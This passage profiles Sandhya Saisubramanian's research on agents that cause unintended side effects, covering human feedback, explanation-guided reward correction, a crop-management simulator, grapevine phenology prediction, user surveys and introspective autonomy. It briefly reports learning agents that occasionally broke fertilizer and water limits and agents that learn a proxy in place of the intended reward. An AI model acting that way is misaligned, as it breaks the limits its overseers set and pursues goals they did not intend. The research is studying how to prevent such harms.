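| Method by Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |

Choosing both the states and the type of feedback worked much better than choosing only one of them. The advantage over the method by Ghosal and colleagues is less certain. The gap in penalty is 1.17 points, the standard error of the new method's average is 1.21, and the article gives no significance test for the penalties.

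The article also combines task reward and penalty in a weighted sum, which Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein had decided against. Without slack, nothing limits how much worse the robot may do its task. In a simulated navigation test, the average task cost was 36.1 for a robot that ignored harm, 51.4 for one with perfect knowledge of it and 64.8 for one using the new method. The authors write that their method does not substantially affect task performance, which is hard to reconcile with a cost 79% higher than that of the robot that ignored harm.

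The method still assumes that people's feedback is accurate, and it still requires the robot to be able to perceive whatever makes an action harmful. In the study, the robot's description of the world already included whether an obstacle was fragile.

### Checking what an agent has learned

A related problem is that several reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. In an early workshop version of their work, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) give the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is walking two dogs. A car trained on examples of drivers stopping in such scenes might have learned to stop for the dogs, and could then fail to stop for a person alone. The full paper, *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, uses explanations to expose such mistakes. A person can reject the agent's explanation even when its behavior looks right, and the agent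 uses that feedback to correct its reward function. They report that the approach was effective in five test domains.

### A simulator for managing crops

The group does its agricultural research with Alan Fern, also at Oregon State, and the AgAID Institute, which the US Department of Agriculture funds. Farming is a difficult setting for reinforcement learning because fertilizer affects the yield only months later, and an agent that experimented in a real field could kill the crop. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) therefore presents a simulator in which agents can practice. The simulator uses WOFOST, an established model of crop growth, and covers 23 annual crops and two perennials, pears and jujubes. Earlier crop simulators for reinforcement learning did not support perennials, which also need care during the dormant season. According to IRAS, the paper won an Outstanding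 Applications Paper Award at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference.

The simulator tracks 210 features of the crop, soil and weather, but an agent normally sees only a few of them, as a farmer would. In the experiments, the agent chose among four amounts each of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water. Standard learning algorithms produced more wheat than a fixed schedule of nitrogen and water every two weeks, though less than the maximum possible. They could not match a simple schedule for jujubes over three seasons.

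The agents also had trouble respecting limits. Solow and colleagues penalized an agent growing potatoes whenever fertilizer ran off the field, but some runoff continued even when the agent could observe both the rainfall and the fertilizer on the soil. In another test, three algorithms learned to grow barley by imitating a trained agent that never exceeded its limits on fertilizer and water. The best of the three matched that agent's yield but occasionally broke the limits. The researchers warn that policies that work in the simulator may not work in a field.

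### Predicting how grapevines develop

The group's crop-prediction research has already reached growers. In *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Crop Prediction Tasks*, Solow, Pesantez-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) predict when wine grapevines will reach bud break, bloom and veraison (the onset of ripening), and how cold it must get to kill their buds. Growers use such forecasts to schedule pruning, irrigation and frost protection. IJCAI accepted the paper in April 2026.

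The usual model for predicting when a vine will reach its next growth stage adds up daily warmth above a base temperature until the total reaches a threshold. If the base is 10°C, a day that averages 16°C adds 6 units. The model is simple but ignores most weather data. A neural network can use all of the data but may make impossible predictions. One network in the study predicted that a vine would bloom, return to bud break and bloom again three days later.

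The team combined the two approaches. A neural network uses each day's weather and the grape variety to adjust the settings of the traditional model, such as the base temperature. The traditional model still makes the prediction, which keeps the stages in order. Because some varieties have few records, the team trained one network on all 32 varieties together, using observations from 1988 to 2025. They tested it on two seasons per variety left out of the training data. The timing error in the table combines all three stages.

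| Model | Error in timing (days) | Error in cold hardiness (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional model that growers use | 18.58 | 2.03 |
| Traditional model, refitted | 12.21 | 1.88 |
| Neural network alone | 8.16 | 1.30 |
| Hybrid | 7.63 | 1.21 |

The hybrid's error was about 60% lower than the traditional model's for timing and 40% lower for cold hardiness. Refitting the traditional model's settings accounted for 6.4 days of the 11-day reduction in timing error. The hybrid was only slightly more accurate than the neural network, and for cold hardiness the difference was not statistically significant. Its main advantages over the network are that its predictions make biological sense and that it performs better in unfamiliar weather.

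Solow and colleagues used synthetic data to test the models on unfamiliar weather, training them on Washington and applying them to other states. The hybrid's timing error rose from 5.9 days in Washington to 8.8 in Vermont, 17.7 in Oregon and 30.4 in California. The neural network's error was at least 78 days in all three other states. They call the hybrid's increase "marginal", which is fair for Vermont but not for California. In June 2026, an IJCAI workshop accepted another paper from the group, on cold-hardiness predictions that generalize beyond a single site.

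The hybrid model now runs on AgWeatherNet, Washington State University's weather service for growers. IRAS describes it as available to 26,000 growers in the Pacific Northwest. That is the number registered with the service, so it does not show how many use the forecasts. The deployment began with the 2026 season and covers only the timing of growth stages. Growers see the new forecast next to the traditional one, and the researchers plan to monitor its long-term impact.

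## Her views on safety and the 2026 CAREER project

Saisubramanian's methods reflect an argument that less severe failures also deserve attention. Discussions of side effects have often centered on catastrophes. In their review of the field for *AI Magazine*, Saisubramanian and colleagues call those discussions essential, but they say developers generally test for catastrophic failures before releasing a system. Lesser harms happen more often and receive less attention, particularly when the only remedy is to withdraw the product and develop a new version. The researchers want users to have tools for dealing with such harms while the system stays in service.

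### Harms that testing misses

The review collects several cases from the news. A robot vacuum in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. According to the review, that problem emerged only after the vacuums reached Asia, and cultural differences between developers and users are one cause of side effects. In an invited talk at the SafeAI workshop in February 2021, Saisubramanian said that side effects also arise when designers overlook details or cannot obtain accurate information.

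These incidents show that such failures get past testing, but not how common they are. The authors conjecture that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not to take a system out of service.

They also distinguish side effects from the value alignment problem, in which an agent's objective conflicts with human values. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move from the street. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, and the cars lacked only the information that they could edge forward to startle the birds. The developers later added it. An unavoidable side effect also does not necessarily mean that the objective is wrong, since a user who understands the problem may accept the system as it is.

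The distinction is less clear for the robot that dirties a rug. Its objective is speed, which leaves out something its owner cares about, so one could reasonably call the objective misaligned. The authors do say that misaligned systems are more likely to cause side effects.

### Seven properties of side effects

The review classifies side effects by seven properties, which help determine what kind of remedy is suitable.

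| Property | Possible values | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Missing a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical; splashing a pedestrian usually is not |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but nobody can undo the breaking of a vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car cannot avoid puddles if every road to its destination has them |
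| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot will often dirty a rug if rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips may scratch the wall only 20% of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may see a scratch without knowing that it is undesirable |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A dirty rug does not stop the robot from delivering its box |

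The severity of a side effect matters most in choosing the remedy. A safety-critical side effect usually requires designers to change the model and test the system again, while an agent can learn to avoid a milder one as it works. Exclusivity affects how soon designers notice a side effect, since they can easily spot one that stops the robot from finishing its task.

The classification also shows that none of the ten methods compared specifically targets harm that happens only some of the time, like the scratched wall. Eight of them, including both that Saisubramanian helped develop, address side effects that always occur under the same conditions. The other two make no distinction.

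To collect more cases, the authors created a public repository where researchers can report side effects. According to its page, Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, each entry gives an incident's setting, date and location, and the collection should help researchers find test cases beyond simple grid worlds. One entry describes a Roomba that chips paint. Another, which Saisubramanian contributed, describes a November 2020 update to Facebook's moderation software that mistakenly blocked advertisements from many small businesses. The Facebook case only loosely fits her definition of a side effect, because blocking the wrong advertisements is a failure at the task itself.

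### What users said about tolerance and trust

Saisubramanian's case for addressing milder harms depends partly on trust. In the SafeAI talk, she argued that users who encounter side effects may stop trusting a system and abandon it, even if it does the task better than people do. She cited 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues for that last point.

She, Zilberstein and Shannon Roberts also surveyed users. They presented the results in the late-breaking work track of the 2021 CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, according to the group's publication list at Oregon State University. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and invited 300 of them to take two surveys. One was about a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and the other was about a self-driving car that jolts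 its passengers by driving fast through potholes or braking hard at stop signs. Each survey received 183 valid responses, according to the slides from her talk.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives detailed percentages. It reports 180 valid responses per survey instead of 183, but the recruitment figures and scenarios match, so this is almost certainly the same study. The researchers invited only people over 30, citing evidence that this group is less likely to game a survey, and discarded responses that were incomplete or took less than a minute.

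| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% | 87.8% for bumps, 57.2% for hard braking |
| Average tolerance score (1–5) | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust is unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may suffer if the system does not improve | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Would take a step to reduce the side effect | 74.5% (add a protective sheet) | 92.5% (install a pothole sensor) |
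| Would pay for it, among those willing | 64.4% (at $10) | 62.0% (at $50) |

The clearest finding is that respondents to the same survey were 30 percentage points less willing to tolerate hard braking than bumps, so people distinguish between degrees of harm even when neither problem is safety-critical. This supports the decision to let an agent learn how severe a side effect is, not just whether it occurs.

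The results on trust are more mixed. About half of the respondents said that side effects would not affect their trust, though Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that reducing side effects is important for improving trust. The numbers better support the narrower conclusion that a large minority would lose trust in a system that kept making the same mistake. This is still a reason to build systems that learn after people start using them.

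All of these answers concern imagined machines. They can show that people's preferences differ and which of two described problems they mind more, but not what someone would do after a robot had sprayed the same wall every week for a year, or whether a person who offers to help would keep doing so. Promising in a survey to put up a protective sheet takes no effort, yet only about 48% of all respondents said they would both use the sheet and pay $10 for it. The sample also excluded younger adults, and the researchers screened respondents for familiarity with AI and fluency in English.

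The driving survey is also weak evidence for environment shaping, the method the study was meant to support. Respondents said whether they would add a sensor to a car, but in the paper's driving simulation, road authorities make the changes. The protective sheet is closer to the kind of change users would make under the method. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein planned to test whether people would choose the same changes as their algorithm.

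Her slides also report two findings without percentages. Respondents were generally willing to let a system perform somewhat worse to avoid side effects, for example by taking a longer route. This tradeoff is the idea behind slack. They were more positive about it for the car, which Saisubramanian attributes to human drivers also taking detours to avoid bumpy roads. Respondents were also willing to give the system feedback, mark out areas where it could operate safely or rearrange its surroundings. The slides describe feedback as the simplest of these.

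The later journal article with Kamar allows for differences between users in its definition of harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues write the penalty for a side effect as

R_N,θ(ζ, E)

Here ζ is the agent's sequence of states and actions, E is the environment and θ is the user's tolerance. A robot that takes the same path across the same rug can therefore receive a large penalty in one home and a small one in another, so designers cannot set the penalty in advance.

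### From human feedback to self-monitoring

Even willing users have limited time to teach a robot. The 2021 talk listed "self-monitoring" among its future directions, and Saisubramanian later developed the idea in a short symposium paper. In *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, Saisubramanian (2024) writes that it is impractical for people to teach an agent about harm from scratch each time it starts working in a new area. She wants agents to detect and correct more of these problems themselves.

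The paper also criticizes how developers evaluate agents. If they score a cleaning robot only on how clean the floor is, they may miss that it sprays water on power sockets. An agent trained on human feedback may also have learned a proxy instead of the intended reward. Average accuracy can hide both problems. When an agent misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether it learned the wrong reward or was given the wrong objective to plan for. Saisubramanian therefore argues that, during training, evaluators should check what an agent has learned as well as how it performs.

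She has already published methods for both ideas. For self-monitoring, she cites her metareasoning research with Justin Svegliato and others, in which the monitor chooses the recovery method that interferes least with the task. For checking rewards, she cites her work with Mahmud and Zilberstein on explanations.

### The CAREER project on introspective autonomy

Saisubramanian's CAREER award, which IRAS announced in April 2026, will fund a larger attempt to make agents aware of what they do not know. The project will run for five years, according to Oregon State University's June 2026 news story *Sandhya Saisubramanian receives NSF CAREER award*. Saisubramanian calls the project's subject "introspective autonomy".

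An introspective agent would assess whether its model is good enough for the situation, decide what information would improve its next decisions and how to get it, and then plan again. Suppose a delivery robot finds its usual sidewalk closed. Its map may have been wrong from the start, it may lack some information about the route, or the world may have changed. If construction workers have closed the sidewalk for a week, the robot should take another route for now but keep the sidewalk on its map.

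The new project is meant to let an agent recognize gaps in its knowledge earlier, and with less help, than agents did in Saisubramanian's papers with Kamar. This is difficult because the agent has to look for the gaps using the same incomplete model that caused them. The earlier robot failed when it could not perceive the rug, because the feedback it received seemed contradictory. An introspective robot could treat such a contradiction as evidence that its description of the world lacks a feature, a problem Saisubramanian had addressed in a coauthored 2021 workshop paper on identifying missing features. But a robot that dirties a rug in an empty house receives no feedback, and nothing in its model indicates a problem.

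Saisubramanian proposes using more sources of information. She told the university that she wants systems to learn from "both direct and indirect signals" in their environment, without frequent help from users. The project will also use a modified version of environment shaping. As the university describes it, the robot senses the protective sheet on a rug and recalculates its path. That could make the method more flexible, but it loses an advantage of the original, which worked even if the robot could perceive neither the rug nor its cover.

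For planning, the project will rank objectives and allow slack, and the priorities can change with context. A vacuum could leave a strip of floor uncleaned if cleaning it might splash a nearby wall. This part has the strongest published basis, because the group had already built and tested such a planner.

Her lab plans to test the new methods on two commercial robots. A Jackal, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath, will travel the sidewalks and streets of the Oregon State campus, where it will encounter pedestrians, cyclists and temporary construction closures. Indoors, a Kinova robotic arm will rearrange objects, stack blocks and wipe kitchen counters. These tests would be much harder than the grid worlds in her early papers.

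A robot that learns by watching people must also work out which parts of their behavior matter. Saisubramanian gives the example of a person who needs coffee in the morning to function well. She doesn't want a robot to conclude that it should start every task with a cup of coffee. If the person always has coffee before working, the robot can't tell from observation alone that the coffee is irrelevant to it. The *AI Magazine* review had already listed biased and delayed feedback among the main obstacles to learning from people. In its 2026 study of feedback, her group still assumed that people's answers were accurate, so the project will have to go beyond the group's published methods to deal with this problem.

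Saisubramanian's long-term goal is that when people see an agent make a mistake, they are fully confident that "it can recognize why it happened and learn to overcome it". The 2021 survey gives this goal some support, since many respondents said their trust would depend on whether the system improved. The planned trials or a new user study would need to test whether people trust an agent more when it can diagnose its own mistakes.

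### Current position

Saisubramanian was an assistant professor at Oregon State University when it reported the award in June 2026. According to her university profile, she teaches AI 539, Safe and Reliable Autonomy, and received an Outstanding Program Committee Member Award from ICAPS 2022, an international conference on automated planning and scheduling. Program committee members review papers submitted to the conference.
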